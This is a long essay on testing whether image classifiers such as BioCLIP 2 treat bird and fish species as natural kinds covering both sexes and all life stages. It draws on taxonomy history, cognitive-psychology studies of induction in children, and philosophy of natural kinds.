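A model that treats male plumage as the mark of a species repeats a mistake European naturalists made with Eclectus parrots, which live in New Guinea and nearby islands. The males are bright green and the females are red and blue, and the naturalists described them as separate species. In the 1870s the German naturalist Adolf Bernhard Meyer, who had collected the birds in New Guinea, reported that the green ones were males and the red ones females. Breeding confirms this, since a green bird and a red bird raise chicks of both colours, whereas comparing the plumage more closely would only have made the two look more distinct.

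Three families of deep-sea fish are a more extreme case. Whalefishes have tiny eyes and huge horizontal mouths. Tapetails have steeply upturned mouths and trail a ribbon from the tail that can be nine times as long as the body. Bignose fishes have small mouths and enormous nasal organs. Johnson, Paxton and colleagues (2009), in *Deep-sea mystery solved*, showed that these are the females, larvae and males of a single family. The specimens themselves contained a clue:

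| Family | Specimens | Where collectors caught them | Sex and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whalefishes | More than 600 | Below 1,000 metres | No larvae, and every mature fish female |
| Tapetails and the related hairyfish | 120 | All but four in the top 200 metres | All immature |
| Bignose fishes | 65 | Mostly below 1,000 metres | All those examined were male |

In 2003 researchers found that the mitochondrial DNA of a tapetail differed from that of a whalefish at only seven of about 16,500 positions. Two members of Johnson's team doubted the result, because the fish looked so different and there was no preserved tapetail specimen to check. Their doubt was reasonable, since a mislabelled sample would have given the same match.

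Fish caught while changing form helped settle the question. The only known specimen of one bignose species still had traces of a tapetail's pelvic fins, a slightly slanted mouth and a gut full of copepods (small crustaceans). A young female whalefish still had three or four of the larva's eight to ten pelvic-fin rays. Further DNA evidence then placed larvae and a male among genera known from females. The differences make sense as parts of one life cycle, in which larvae gorge on copepods near the surface, females grow large jaws for bigger prey, and males stop feeding, lose their stomachs and live off a massive liver.

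Even then, Johnson and colleagues had to match the three forms within each species. Biologists have the same problem with deep-sea eels. They had matched few of the roughly 30 species known from adults with their larvae, according to Poulsen, Miller and colleagues (2018) in *Resolving deep-sea pelagic saccopharyngiform eel mysteries*.

These cases limit what a tester can expect of a model. Nobody who had seen only green Eclectus parrots could have worked out that the females were red. A network can't either, unless labels, captions or pictures of breeding pairs link the red and green forms.

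### How sex becomes a proxy

If most training pictures of mallards show green-headed drakes, the few pictures of hens do little to make a network learn more than the green head. The network may memorise those few pictures instead, as Sagawa and colleagues' network apparently memorised its 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land.

Collectors have long favoured males, and a 2019 study of five leading natural history museums found that 60% of their bird specimens were male, according to the National Wildlife Federation. This matters for image models because museum specimens are a large part of some training sets. *BIOCLIP 2* (Gu, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on 214 million pictures of living things, about 52 million of them from museums.

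But if males make up 60% of the specimens, a model that recognised only males would miss the other 40%, and a tester would notice. The sex labels in NABirds are much more lopsided, but they exaggerate the imbalance. Gu and colleagues took 20 test pictures of females from each of 81 NABirds species, and those 1,620 pictures already outnumber the 1,163 that Sridharan found labelled "female". We also can't infer the share of males in bird photographs generally from one dataset, so an auditor has to count the sexes in the pictures that trained the model.

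The sex labels may themselves rest on a proxy. *Collecting whales*, a study of Nordic museums, notes that people usually take a narwhal with a tusk for a male, although some females grow one too. *Male-like female morphs in hummingbirds* searched 16,542 museum specimens for females that look like males, excluding birds tagged "sexed by plumage" because a collector who relied on plumage would have recorded male-like females as males. Similarly, an annotator who calls every brown mallard a hen will put summer drakes in the wrong group, and the model's accuracy on "hens" will then be its accuracy on brown mallards.

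Sex can also be correlated with background. In winter, female golden-winged warblers use low-lying forests in Central America that are more vulnerable to destruction, and between 2000 and 2016 they lost twice as much winter habitat as the males. If a model did worse on winter photographs of females, the cause could be either the plumage or the forest, so the tester would need males and females photographed in similar places. A survey whose model recognised only males could also miss the females' greater habitat loss.

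### One label or several

CUB-200-2011, an older collection of bird photographs, has one class for each of its 200 species. NABirds has 555 classes for 400 species because some sexes, ages and colour forms have their own classes.

A single label tells the network that hens and drakes belong together, but the accuracy for that label doesn't show how the network does on each. Separate labels let a tester read off the accuracy for each form, but then nothing in the labels tells the network that the two classes are one species. If it calls a hen a "male mallard", it has chosen the wrong class but the right species. The tester can allow for this by adding the probabilities:

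P(mallard) = P(male mallard) + P(female mallard)

A high score on this sum shows that the network can recognise both forms, but not that it has a single concept covering both, because the tester combined the two forms in the sum.

Separate classes also preserve the annotators' mistakes about which forms exist. NABirds divides its 202 pictures of white-throated sparrows into "white-striped" and "tan-striped/immature", which implies that tan stripes are a sign of youth. But Sridharan explains that tan-striped birds keep their stripes for life. The two colours go with a difference in the chromosomes, and birds of one colour mate with birds of the other. Sridharan describes this as four sexes, though a biologist might prefer to say two sexes with two forms each. Because the second class mixes adults of one form with young birds, a tester can't use it to measure accuracy by age.

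### Where accuracy by sex or stage is missing

In *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020), Anderson, Gwilliam and colleagues looked for pictures that every model misclassifies. FGVC stands for fine-grained visual categorization, the task of telling similar categories apart. The researchers trained five of the best classifiers of the time on a corrected version of CUB, and all five misclassified the same 192 of its 5,661 test pictures. They sorted these pictures by eye into four groups. One group contained birds whose appearance was probably too rare in the training set, including females, young birds, and birds in unusual poses or against unusual backgrounds. The researchers didn't count the sexes and ages separately, so we don't know how many of the 192 pictures showed females or young birds.

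They also tested classifiers trained on CUB on new pictures of the same 200 species from the nature website iNaturalist. Accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%. Some of the new pictures showed only nests or eggs, so how much of the drop counts as error depends partly on whether an egg is a member of its species. A specification should define this.

Dragonflies and beetles should provide a better test, because their larvae look very different from the adults and the sexes often differ. *Performance of computer vision algorithms for fine-grained classification using crowdsourced insect images* (Pucci, Kalkman and Stowell, 2024) compared nine networks on 628,189 pictures of dragonflies and damselflies and 849,296 pictures of beetles. The data include records of sex and of forms such as egg, larva, adult and cast skin. The best network scored 93.6% on the dragonflies and damselflies and 89.8%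 on the beetles.

However, Pucci and colleagues report accuracy only overall and by species, not by sex or stage. The best network misclassified about 8,000 of the 125,722 dragonfly and damselfly test pictures. The published figures don't show whether those errors fall evenly across the forms or include most of the larvae. Since the records exist, the researchers could find out by sorting the network's existing answers by sex and stage.

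They did find that the networks had trouble with rare species. Every network averaged below 20% accuracy on beetle species with fewer than 20 training pictures. Networks may do better on rare forms of common species, because those forms share a label with pictures of the common form, but this only helps if the forms have some visible feature in common.

### Teaching one form and testing another

A direct test is to teach the model a species from one form and see whether it recognises the others. Many networks turn a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it. A tester can leave such a network unchanged, fit a small classifier to its embeddings of male ducks from several species, and then test the classifier on females of the same species. With a model that takes pictures in a prompt, the tester can show it labelled males and ask which species each female belongs to. If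 the model is an already trained classifier with fixed classes, the tester can only show it the females and record its answers.

The test also needs females of related species. Without them, a model could get every mallard hen right by calling any brown duck a mallard. Suppose a tester shows three classifiers 60 mallard drakes, 60 mallard hens, and 60 black ducks and gadwall hens, which are also brown. The table shows how many each classifier calls "mallard".

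| Classifier | Mallard drakes | Mallard hens | Other brown ducks | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58 | 4 | 1 | Male mallards, or green-headed ducks |
| B | 58 | 56 | 51 | Green-headed drakes plus brown ducks in general |
| C | 58 | 50 | 6 | The species, with some errors |

B recognises more mallard hens than C, so a tester who left out the other brown ducks would wrongly choose B. C's score may be close to the best possible if ornithologists can't identify every hen from these photographs.

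The same design works for age, with ducklings of other species as the look-alikes. The tester should crop out any adult swimming beside the ducklings, since the model could identify the species from the adult without recognising the ducklings.

A model may pass any of these tests because its original training included many labelled hens, from which it had already learned which hens go with which drakes. This is fine for a company that only wants hens identified correctly. But passing doesn't show that the model would connect the sexes of a species whose females it had never seen, and the Eclectus case suggests that making that connection is often impossible.

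### What BioCLIP 2 does with sex and age

Gu and colleagues' work on BioCLIP 2 is the most detailed study of these questions. Their training set covers 952,257 taxa, the named groups of biological classification. Each picture comes with the organism's scientific and common names and its place in the hierarchy from kingdom to species, where these are known. The taxonomic labels don't mention sex or life stage.

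BioCLIP 2 started from a version of CLIP, and its training works in a similar way. One network turns a picture into an embedding *z*, and another turns each label *k* into an embedding *c*ₖ. If *s* is the correct label, training tries to reduce

−log [exp(*z* · *c*ₛ / τ) / Σₖ exp(*z* · *c*ₖ / τ)]

The dot product *z* · *c*ₖ measures how well a picture and a label match, and the temperature τ sets how sharply the model distinguishes good matches from poorer ones. The loss falls when a picture's vector moves towards its own label's vector and away from those of other labels.

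This formula does not reward the model for keeping hens and drakes apart. Researchers had found that long training on class labels can make all the pictures in a class converge on one point, an effect called neural collapse. To check whether this happened, Gu and colleagues trained versions of the model on 1 million, 10 million, 50 million and 214 million pictures and gave each version two tests.

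In the alignment test, a species classifier was trained on one form and tested on another. For sex, it was trained on females of 81 bird species and tested on males. For life stage, it was trained on juveniles and tested on adults. In the differentiation test, a classifier had to tell the two forms apart. Accuracy on both tests improved as the model's training set grew, so versions of the model trained on more images were better both at identifying species regardless of sex and at telling the sexes apart.

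For the mallard, the auditor's main worry is the opposite direction, from drakes to hens, because a classifier trained on drakes can rely on the green head, which hens lack. A classifier trained on hens must use features such as the bill or wing patch, which drakes may share. Good results from females to males therefore don't guarantee good results from males to females, and an auditor should test both.

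Gu and colleagues explain their results by the directions in which the embeddings vary. The differences between males and females, or juveniles and adults, become more nearly orthogonal (at right angles) to the differences between species. To measure this, they take the difference between the forms of each species and calculate how much of it lies within the space spanned by the species' typical embeddings, or prototypes:

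ρ = ‖*U*ᵀ*D*‖² / ‖*D*‖²

The columns of *D* are the differences between forms. The columns of *U* are perpendicular directions that span the space of the species prototypes. If ρ is 1, the differences lie entirely within that space, and if it is 0, they lie entirely outside it. Gu and colleagues' graphs show ρ falling as the training set grows, for both sex and life stage.

Even a random direction would have a low ρ. The embeddings have 768 dimensions, so its average ρ would be about 81/768, or 0.11, against a space spanned by 81 species, and only 0.004 against one spanned by three. The fall in ρ with more training data is better evidence that training changed something, since the number of dimensions stayed the same.

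They also measured how distinct the forms are, by dividing the squared distance between the average male and the average female by the spread within each sex. This ratio rose with scale because, although the distance between the males and females of a species shrank, the spread among birds of the same sex shrank faster.

### What the theorem assumes

Gu and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why sex differences can survive this training. Let μₛ be the prototype of species *s*, and let δ be the difference between a particular picture and that prototype. For small δ, the extra loss that the difference causes is approximately

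(1 / 2τ²) × [Σₖ *w*ₖ(δ · μₖ)² − (δ · μₛ)²]

Here *w*ₖ is the probability the model gives to species *k* when a picture's embedding lies exactly at the prototype of *s*. If δ is at right angles to every prototype, all the dot products are zero and the difference doesn't affect the loss. Otherwise, the increase in loss comes mainly from species with a noticeable *w*ₖ, which are the ones the model still confuses with *s*. Training therefore tends to keep a mallard hen's embedding from shifting away from the mallard prototype toward the black duck, but does little to remove differences in other directions.

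The theorem explicitly assumes that the species prototypes are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the model already separates the species well. The proof also assumes that the model gives almost all of its probability to the right species at the prototype, and that each picture is already much closer to its own species' prototype than the prototypes are to one another.

If hens are close to the mallard prototype, the model already treats them as mallards, which is what the auditor wanted to find out. So the theorem can explain how a model that recognises hens might still represent their sex, but it can't show that a model recognises hens.

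The assumption about prototypes is also least secure for closely related species, where a tester most needs it. Mallards and American black ducks have the same label at every rank down to the genus, and Gu and colleagues say that shared ranks make related species harder to separate. A 768-dimensional space also has at most 768 mutually orthogonal directions. With 952,257 taxa, there may be no direction orthogonal to all the prototypes, so "orthogonal to species differences" has to mean orthogonal to the differences among the species in a particular test.

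### What the geometry shows about hens

If the difference between a hen and the mallard prototype really is orthogonal to every species prototype, the hen gets the same species scores as the prototype itself:

(μₛ + δ) · μₖ = μₛ · μₖ for every species *k*

A classifier that uses these scores would then treat hens and drakes alike, although another classifier could still determine the bird's sex from δ. This is a good arrangement for a species with several forms, because the model can put hens and drakes in one category without erasing the differences between them.

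A model can still misclassify hens when ρ is small. Because ρ is a share of squared length, a value of 0.04 means that a fifth of the difference's length lies within the species space (√0.04 = 0.2). As an invented example, suppose that the average hen and the average drake are 1 unit apart, and that the prototypes of the mallard and the black duck are 0.3 apart. If the average drake sits at the mallard prototype and the average hen is shifted 0.2 towards the black duck, she is past the halfway mark at 0.15, and the model will call her a black duck. A tester should therefore compare the shift with the distance to the nearest look-alike.

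Gu and colleagues also calculate ρ over many species together, so the overall value could be good even if the value for mallards is bad. An auditor would need the value for mallards and, more importantly, the number of mallard hens the model gets wrong. The auditor would also need an intervention to find out which directions the model uses when it answers, because the geometry alone doesn't show this.

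ρ also doesn't measure whether the model represents sex the same way across species. The step from hen to drake could point in one direction for mallards and in another for shovelers, and both could be orthogonal to the species differences. If the steps were parallel, the model would have something like a general variable for sex.

### When the proxy is a kind of its own

A general variable for sex might itself correspond to a natural kind. Khalidi argues in *Are Sexes Natural Kinds?* that "female" and "male" are natural kinds among animals. He takes a natural kind to be a fairly stable cluster of properties, some of which tend to cause others. Biologists call the form that produces the larger sex cells female and the form that produces the smaller ones male. According to a common evolutionary explanation, the larger cells take more resources to make, and this has tended to make males compete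 for mates and females choose more carefully. We can therefore infer something about an animal's ornaments, weapons and care of the young from its sex, even if we don't know its species.

These kinds cut across species. A mallard hen is grouped with a mallard drake by species and with a shoveler hen by sex, but the drake and the shoveler hen share neither. Khalidi sees no problem with this, because other good candidates for natural kinds also cut across one another.

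Dupré objects that the sexes vary too much from species to species for "male" and "female" to explain anything across the animal kingdom. Khalidi answers that we should expect exceptions because sex interacts with other causes, and that narrower categories such as "female bird" may still be natural kinds if the broad ones fail. The narrower claim seems safer and is enough to affect an audit of a bird classifier.

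Franklin-Hall, in *The Animal Sexes as Historical Explanatory Kinds*, gives more weight to the exceptions. Male giant water bugs carry the eggs on their backs, and in some shorebirds the female is the brighter sex. Apart from the size of their sex cells, there may be nothing that all males or all females share. She explains the general trends by a long series of evolutionary steps. Early animals differed in the size of their sex cells, which made other differences more likely, and these made further ones more likely. For example, because sperm could already swim, fertilisation could move inside the female more easily than inside the male, which later favoured pregnancy in females.

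On Franklin-Hall's view, an animal is male if the process that formed its reproductive traits descends from the one at work in its earliest sperm-producing animal ancestors. The size of its sex cells is then a very good cue to its sex, but not the criterion. She concludes that the sexes help explain the trends but is unsure whether they are natural kinds, partly because they predict so little about any particular species.

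On either account, "male" is a different type of proxy from "duck on a pond", and evidence that a model's category is projectable doesn't show that the category is the species. The tester has to ask about something that is true of the species but not of its males alone, or the reverse. If the model can answer questions about the birds it calls mallards, the tester could ask whether any of them lay eggs.

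## Testing whether the model reasons about the category as a natural kind

Someone who understands "mallard" as a species can do more than tell mallards from other birds. She can infer that a mallard hen she has never examined probably shares a newly discovered feature of a drake's liver, and she knows that dyeing the hen green wouldn't change its species. A tester can check whether a model that sorts ducks correctly also has these two abilities.

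Theories of natural kinds explain why this is a stronger test than sorting. Objects can be sorted by any property. OECS gives the example of "round and green things", which include Granny Smith apples and some tennis balls. A machine could sort these perfectly, but nobody could infer anything else about an object from its membership in the category. A natural kind supports further inferences because its members' properties share causes, such as the mechanisms in Boyd's HPC theory.

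A model that treats mallards as a kind should extend a new fact about one mallard to others, including those that look different. A model that follows the rule "green head" might label most photographs the same way, but it should extend the fact to birds with green heads.

### When category and appearance conflict

In *Categories and induction in young children*, Gelman and Markman (1986) tested 59 four-year-olds in three groups. The main group saw 20 sets of three pictures, such as a tropical fish, a dolphin and a shark that looked like the dolphin. The experimenter called both the tropical fish and the shark "fish". She said that the tropical fish stays underwater to breathe and the dolphin pops above the water to breathe, then asked how the shark breathes. Adults had rated the look-alike pairs at 5.49 on a seven-point similarity scale and the same-category pairs at 2.46, so a child who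 went by appearance would have chosen the dolphin's way of breathing.

The other groups and the follow-up studies served as controls. With two possible answers, guessing would give 50%.

| Test | Answers that followed the category |
|---|---|
| Label and appearance in conflict | 68% |
| Same test, after the experimenter explained that both answers were good and the child should pick the best | 73% |
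| Label and appearance in agreement (the shark called a "dolphin") | 88% |
| Third picture alone, with no facts about the others | 53% |
| Different words for the same category, such as "rabbit" and "bunny" | 63% |
| An arbitrary choice, such as which coloured dot to put on the picture | 57%, not reliably above chance |
| Properties that depend on size or shape, such as weight | 49% |
| Adults, with harder properties and a conflict | 86% |

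In the main group, 37% of the children consistently followed the category and none consistently followed appearance. The 53% shows that they didn't already know the answers. The 49% is an average over children who behaved very differently. Of the 20, four consistently followed appearance, four consistently followed the category, and 12 did neither. So four-year-olds have only partly worked out which properties to extend.

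The experimenter told the children each animal's category, so the study shows how they used categories they were given but not how they would have sorted the pictures themselves. Some psychologists also suspect that young children treat a shared name as one more shared feature. The result with synonyms is evidence against simple word-matching, though 63% is only modestly above chance.

Word-matching is a greater worry with a language model, which could attach a fact to the word "mallard" and repeat it wherever the word appears. A tester can make word-matching harder by calling one bird a mallard and the other *Anas platyrhynchos*, or by using photographs without names. The tester should also invent the property, so that the model can't recall the answer.

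In a mallard version of the test, the tester might tell the model that a mallard drake's liver makes one enzyme and a mottled duck's liver makes another, then show it a mallard hen and ask which enzyme she makes. The hen looks like the mottled duck but is the same species as the drake. The tester would also ask about the hen without giving either fact, to find out which answer the model already favours.

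The model should not extend every property from a drake to a hen. A good test therefore includes properties with different expected patterns.

| New fact about one mallard drake | Mallard hen | Drake shoveler |
|---|---|---|
| His liver makes an unusual enzyme | Probably shares it | Less likely to share it |
| A gland beside his testes makes an unusual hormone | Doesn't share it | May share it |
| His head looks black in poor light | Doesn't share it | Shares it |
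| He has a metal ring on his left leg | No reason to expect it | No reason to expect it |

Suppose the model gives a mallard hen and a drake shoveler each a 30% chance of having the enzyme before it is told that a mallard drake has it. If the estimates then rise to 80% for the hen and 50% for the shoveler, the model is generalising mainly by species. If they rise to 50% for the hen and 80% for the shoveler, it is relying on either sex or head colour. Testing a drake gadwall, which doesn't have a green head, would help to distinguish between these two.

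People also draw different inferences for different properties. They expect an animal's relatives to share a newly found gene, but they may expect a disease to occur in animals that eat the same food. If a model is told that a mallard has a parasite from its pond, it may be reasoning well when it predicts the parasite in geese from that pond more than in mallards from another county.

### What similarity can explain without kinds

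In 1990 the psychologist Daniel Osherson and colleagues published the best-known account of category-based induction, the extension of a property from some categories to others. The researchers asked adults which of two arguments better supported its conclusion, using properties the adults had few prior beliefs about. They found an argument about all mammals stronger when its premises mentioned very different mammals, such as hippos and hamsters, rather than similar ones, such as hippos and rhinos.

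Osherson and colleagues explained this with a formula:

strength = α × similarity + (1 − α) × coverage

Similarity here means how much the premise categories resemble the conclusion category. Coverage measures how well the premises represent the smallest category that includes everything in the argument. It is the average, across all members of that category, of each member's similarity to the premise most like it. The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and can differ from person to person.

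As an invented example, suppose there are only four ducks: the mallard, black duck, shoveler and eider. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mallard and black duck have a similarity of 0.9, both have a similarity of 0.6 to the shoveler, and the eider has a similarity of 0.3 to each of the others. When the conclusion is about all ducks, both terms of the formula equal the coverage:

Mallard and black duck as premises: (1 + 1 + 0.6 + 0.3) ÷ 4 = 0.725

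Mallard and eider as premises: (1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.875

The more varied pair of premises gives the stronger argument, which matches people's judgments, but the calculation uses only similarities and a list of ducks. A network whose embeddings put similar birds close together could reproduce the human preference without representing that mallards have something in common beneath their appearance. The preference for varied premises is therefore weak evidence of reasoning about kinds. A test in which category and similarity support different answers, like Gelman and Markman's, is more informative. Some of these patterns are much clearer among American students than in other populations, so a model that departs from them hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

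### Changing the animal

Another way to study a concept is to ask what would make something no longer count as an example of it. JoVE's *Categories and Inductive Inferences* describes a study in which the psychologist Frank Keil told children about a raccoon that was altered, step by step, until it looked exactly like a skunk, black with a white stripe. It was also given implanted glands that made it smell like one. Keil then asked the children which animal it was. In a parallel story, someone turned a tyre into a shoe.

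In JoVE's version of the experiment, children aged five, seven and nine score 3 points for saying that the animal is still a raccoon and 2 if they are unsure or think it is a mixture. Five-year-olds tend to be undecided or go by the new appearance, while older children increasingly say "raccoon". At all three ages, children typically accept that the tyre has become a shoe.

Keil also used stories about discoveries, in which an animal that looked like a horse turned out to have the insides of a cow. Older children tended to call it a cow, but they reached this answer later and less confidently than in the stories about alterations. This suggests that they cared about an animal's history as well as its insides.

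A tester could write a story in which a farmer dyes a mallard hen's head green. The model should answer that she is still a mallard and a hen, that her ducklings will be mallards, and that her new feathers will grow in brown. A model could pass by always answering that nothing has changed, so the test also needs a control like Keil's tyre, such as a mallard decoy that becomes a shoveler decoy when a carver repaints it. The tester should also avoid the raccoon and the skunk, since Keil's experiment is probably in a language model's training data.

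The dyed hen is a poor test for an ordinary image classifier. The classifier receives only the final picture and no information about the farmer, so a wrong answer may just mean that the dye hid useful evidence.

Another test is to ask the model about an animal raised by a different species. *Why essences are essential in the psychology of concepts* (Ahn, Kalish and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment in which Gelman and Henry Wellman told children about a baby cow raised with pigs. The children typically expected it to grow up to moo and have a straight tail. Similarly, a mallard drake raised among geese will still grow a green head, but he may court geese, because young ducks learn what a mate looks like partly from the birds around them. A model that expects all his traits to follow from his parentage is reasoning as the children did, and it will be wrong about his courtship.

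### Essences or causal laws

Psychologists disagree about what these answers reveal. *Childhood Essentialism* (Gelman, 2025) defines essentialism as the intuitive belief that certain categories, such as "tiger", have an underlying reality beyond surface appearances. On this view, children think the raccoon is still a raccoon because the operation did not change that underlying reality.

Strevens (2000), in *The essentialist aspect of naive theories*, argues that children can infer an animal's properties from its kind without believing that the kind has an essence. They need only accept causal laws such as "something about being a tiger causes stripes", without any opinion about what that something is. A child who hears that an animal is a squirrel, and believes that something about being a squirrel makes animals eat bugs, can infer that this one eats bugs even if it looks like a rabbit.

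Ahn and colleagues, including Gelman, reply that children do have opinions about that something. Strevens had explained the children's answers about the cow by noting that they were told it was a cow. But in a related test, four-year-olds heard about a seed that came out of an apple and went into a flowerpot with flowers. They typically predicted that it would grow into an apple tree, although nobody had called it an apple seed.

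Another objection is that Strevens doesn't explain which regularities count as laws. Hunters killed the dodos, but people don't think that something about being a dodo causes dodos to be killed by hunters. To rule out such a law, a child needs some idea of which causes are biological. Strevens's account would also allow some tigers to have stripes because of their genes and others because of their diet. But Ahn and colleagues cite experiments in which people preferred to group things by a shared underlying cause.

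These are good reasons to think that people believe more than a list of causal laws. They don't show that people believe in a hidden ingredient that determines membership. Ahn and colleagues say that an essence needn't be defining or have a particular location, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. Tobia, Newman and Knobe found that people use two opposing sets of criteria for natural kinds, which complicates both positions.

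Both accounts predict the same answers to the stories about the hen and the drake, so those stories can't settle this dispute for a model. A more revealing story would describe three ducks. The first has a green head because of its genes, the second has a green head because of algae on its feathers, and the third is brown but has the same genes as the first. If the model expects the third duck to share the first duck's other properties, it is grouping the ducks by a common cause.

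An auditor should grade such answers against biology, not children's intuitions. Most philosophers of biology deny that species have essences, so a model can be too essentialist, for example by classifying every hybrid between a mallard and a black duck as really one or the other.

### Whether verbal answers reveal the concept used for sorting

A model that takes both text and pictures may have read that mallard hens are brown and lay eggs, yet fail to recognise one in a photograph. Its verbal answers would then be evidence of what it learned from text, but not of what makes it call a picture "mallard".

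The tester can connect the two by asking the same questions with names and with photographs. Suppose the model extends the enzyme from a drake to a mallard hen in 57 of 60 trials when the tester names the hen, but in only 31 of 60 when the tester shows her photograph without a name. In a separate session, the model identifies 32 of the 60 photographs as mallards. The useful figure is the overlap:

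| | Extends the enzyme | Doesn't extend it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the hen as a mallard | 30 | 2 |
| Doesn't identify her | 1 | 27 |

In this invented case, the model's inferences closely follow its classifications. This is good evidence that the model uses its sorting category to make inferences too, and that it is less capable with pictures than its good answers about named hens suggest. If the model were equally likely to infer the enzyme in hens it identified and hens it didn't, its verbal answers would be little evidence about its visual category.

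The overlap is still a correlation, since blurred photographs could make both tasks harder. The tester should therefore use clear pictures and include mottled ducks, some of which the model will probably mistake for mallards. If the model infers that the ducks it mistakes for mallards also have the enzyme, its inference is based on its own category, including its mistakes.

### What BioCLIP 2 picked up beyond species names

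An image model that gives no verbal answers needs a different test. Gu and colleagues, whose results on sex and life stage are in the previous section, also tested BioCLIP 2 on properties that aren't part of its species labels. They left the model unchanged and trained small classifiers on its embeddings.

In the FishNet test, the classifier answered nine yes-or-no questions about each fish's habitat and ecological role, such as whether it can live in fresh water. A fish counted as correct only if all nine answers were right. In AwA2, a collection of pictures of 50 kinds of animal, the classifier learned 85 traits from 45 kinds and predicted them for the other five. The AwA2 score is the average F1, which penalises both missed traits and traits predicted wrongly.

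| Model | How it learned | FishNet | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Pictures and captions; BioCLIP 2's starting point | 27.9% | 61.6% |
| SigLIP | Pictures and captions | 31.9% | 67.3% |
| DINOv2 | Pictures without labels | 37.4% | 48.6% |
| BioCLIP 2 | CLIP's training, then 214 million pictures with biological labels | 39.8% | 69.5% |

A FishNet score of 39.8% is better than it looks, because it would correspond to about 90% accuracy on each of the nine questions if errors were independent.

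BioCLIP 2 clearly improved on its starting point, but the other models' scores make it doubtful that the improvement came from inferences about species. DINOv2 had no species labels and came within 2.4 points of BioCLIP 2 on FishNet, so visible features alone, perhaps body shape or an aquarium or reef in the background, can probably account for most of BioCLIP 2's score. On AwA2, SigLIP came within 2.2 points without specialised training in biology.

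The results also depend partly on the small classifiers. The one for FishNet learned from 75,631 pictures with habitat labels. Its success shows that habitat can be predicted from the embeddings, but not that BioCLIP 2 itself infers habitat. If the same species appear in the training and test pictures, the classifier could also have learned the habitats species by species. AwA2 is a stricter test because it holds out whole kinds of animal. But it includes both visible traits, such as stripes, and traits that usually aren't visible, such as being active at night, so an auditor would want separate scores for the two.

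The beak result concerns Darwin's finches, a group of related birds from the Galápagos and Cocos Island. When Gu and colleagues plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, the finches lay roughly in order of beak size. Warbler finches, which pick tiny arthropods from leaves, have the smallest beaks, while ground finches have larger ones for cracking seeds. The original CLIP model had mixed warbler finches with tree finches.

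This is a weak case for inference, because most photographs of a bird show its beak. Relatedness could also produce the order. The groups with different beaks are different branches of the family tree, and they mostly have different genus names, which were in the training labels. The mapping method, t-SNE, mainly keeps nearby points together, so the left-to-right order may mean little.

Gu and colleagues attribute the model's grouping of ecologically similar species to the taxonomic labels. They tested this on a smaller training set by removing the higher ranks and keeping only the scientific names, and the FishNet score fell by 1.3 points. The drop is small, but a scientific name includes the genus, so the model still had some information about which species are related.

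To separate inference from direct reading, a tester needs a property that the picture doesn't show. Nest site would work for ducks, since mallards usually nest on the ground and goldeneyes in tree holes, and a photograph of a duck on open water shows neither. The tester could fit a classifier for nest site to pictures of drakes from many species, then test it on hens. If the classifier succeeds mainly on hens whose species the model recognises, it is probably inferring nest site from species. If it does just as well on hens the model can't identify, it is probably using something visible, such as body shape.

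### Why separable groups may not be kinds

A classifier can also separate two groups very accurately when neither is a natural kind. Neuroscientists have long disputed whether this is true of male and female brains. According to the University of Melbourne, machine-learning algorithms can predict a person's sex from a brain scan with 80 to 90% accuracy, and some researchers conclude that the algorithms must be recognising an underlying difference. *Breakthrough AI model distinguishes male and female brains with over 90% accuracy* (Dolan, 2024) reports a higher figure for scans of brain activity. The neuroscientist Daphna Joel, however, would accept the categories only if knowing that someone had a "female brain" allowed researchers to predict other features of that brain.

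Ward (2026), in *Natural Kinds and Machine Learning*, argues that both sides of the debate over male and female brains make implausible assumptions about what a kind is. Using cluster theories of kinds instead, she concludes that male and female brains are not natural kinds. More broadly, she argues that supervised classification, in which an algorithm learns to reproduce labels people supply, differs from scientific classification.

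An invented example shows how the two can come apart. Suppose researchers measure 44 features of each brain. On every feature, the average man and the average woman differ by 0.3 standard deviations, and within each sex the features are unrelated. The best possible accuracy from *n* such features is

Φ(0.3 × √*n* ÷ 2)

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. One feature gives 56%, barely better than guessing, but all 44 together give 84%. Yet sex accounts for only about 2% of the variation in each feature, and knowing one feature of a brain says almost nothing about the others. The classifier succeeds by adding up many slight differences, and there is no cluster of properties for it to have found.

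A real classifier may use an even simpler method. Tune FM's *Are there male and female brains?* (2020) reports that algorithms that classify brain scans by sex rely strongly on head size, which is larger in men on average. When researchers used algorithms to group scans without sex labels, the resulting brain types were about as common in women as in men. Even so, *Because the machine can discriminate* describes how some researchers already regarded male and female brains as categorically distinct, and machine learning gave them a method that matched their view.

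Ward's conclusion is compatible with Khalidi's view that "male" and "female" are natural kinds of animal, because an animal's sex may predict a good deal about its reproduction and little about its brain. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a classifier's accuracy on "mallard" that it has learned a category whose members share further properties, since a classifier might be just as accurate at separating ducks photographed with two different brands of camera.

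### Whether clustering finds kinds

Ward allows that some unsupervised methods, which receive no labels, might help identify kinds if researchers use them cautiously. The philosophers David Watson and Tom Sterkenburg debated a stronger claim in 2023. Mollema (2024), in *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds*, recounts Watson's view that people learn to identify natural kinds through clustering algorithms "or something very much like them". A clustering algorithm divides examples into groups whose members are close together.

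Sterkenburg objected that people make the important decisions beforehand, when they choose how to measure distance and how many groups to look for. He also cited a proof that no ideal clustering algorithm is possible and argued that the field lacks a clear standard of success.

Four ducks, a drake and a hen from each of two species, mallard and shoveler, illustrate his point about distance. Suppose that in some set of measurements the drake and hen of each species are 2 units apart, while mallards and shovelers of the same sex are 1 unit apart at right angles to this. The *k*-means algorithm divides the birds into a given number of groups, *k*, and is designed to minimise the total squared distance from each bird to the centre of its group. With *k* = 2, grouping by sex gives a total of 1 and grouping by species a total of 4, so grouping by sex is best. Multiplying the measurements that distinguish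 the species by 3 changes the totals to 9 and 4, so grouping by species becomes best.

Watson replied that these choices are part of the algorithm, and that researchers can test whether clusters remain stable when the data change and hold in new data. But in the duck example both groupings would pass these tests, because sex and species are both real differences. Watson can accept this, since he thinks different groupings may correctly answer different questions. Someone still has to choose the question, and an auditor does this in the written specification.

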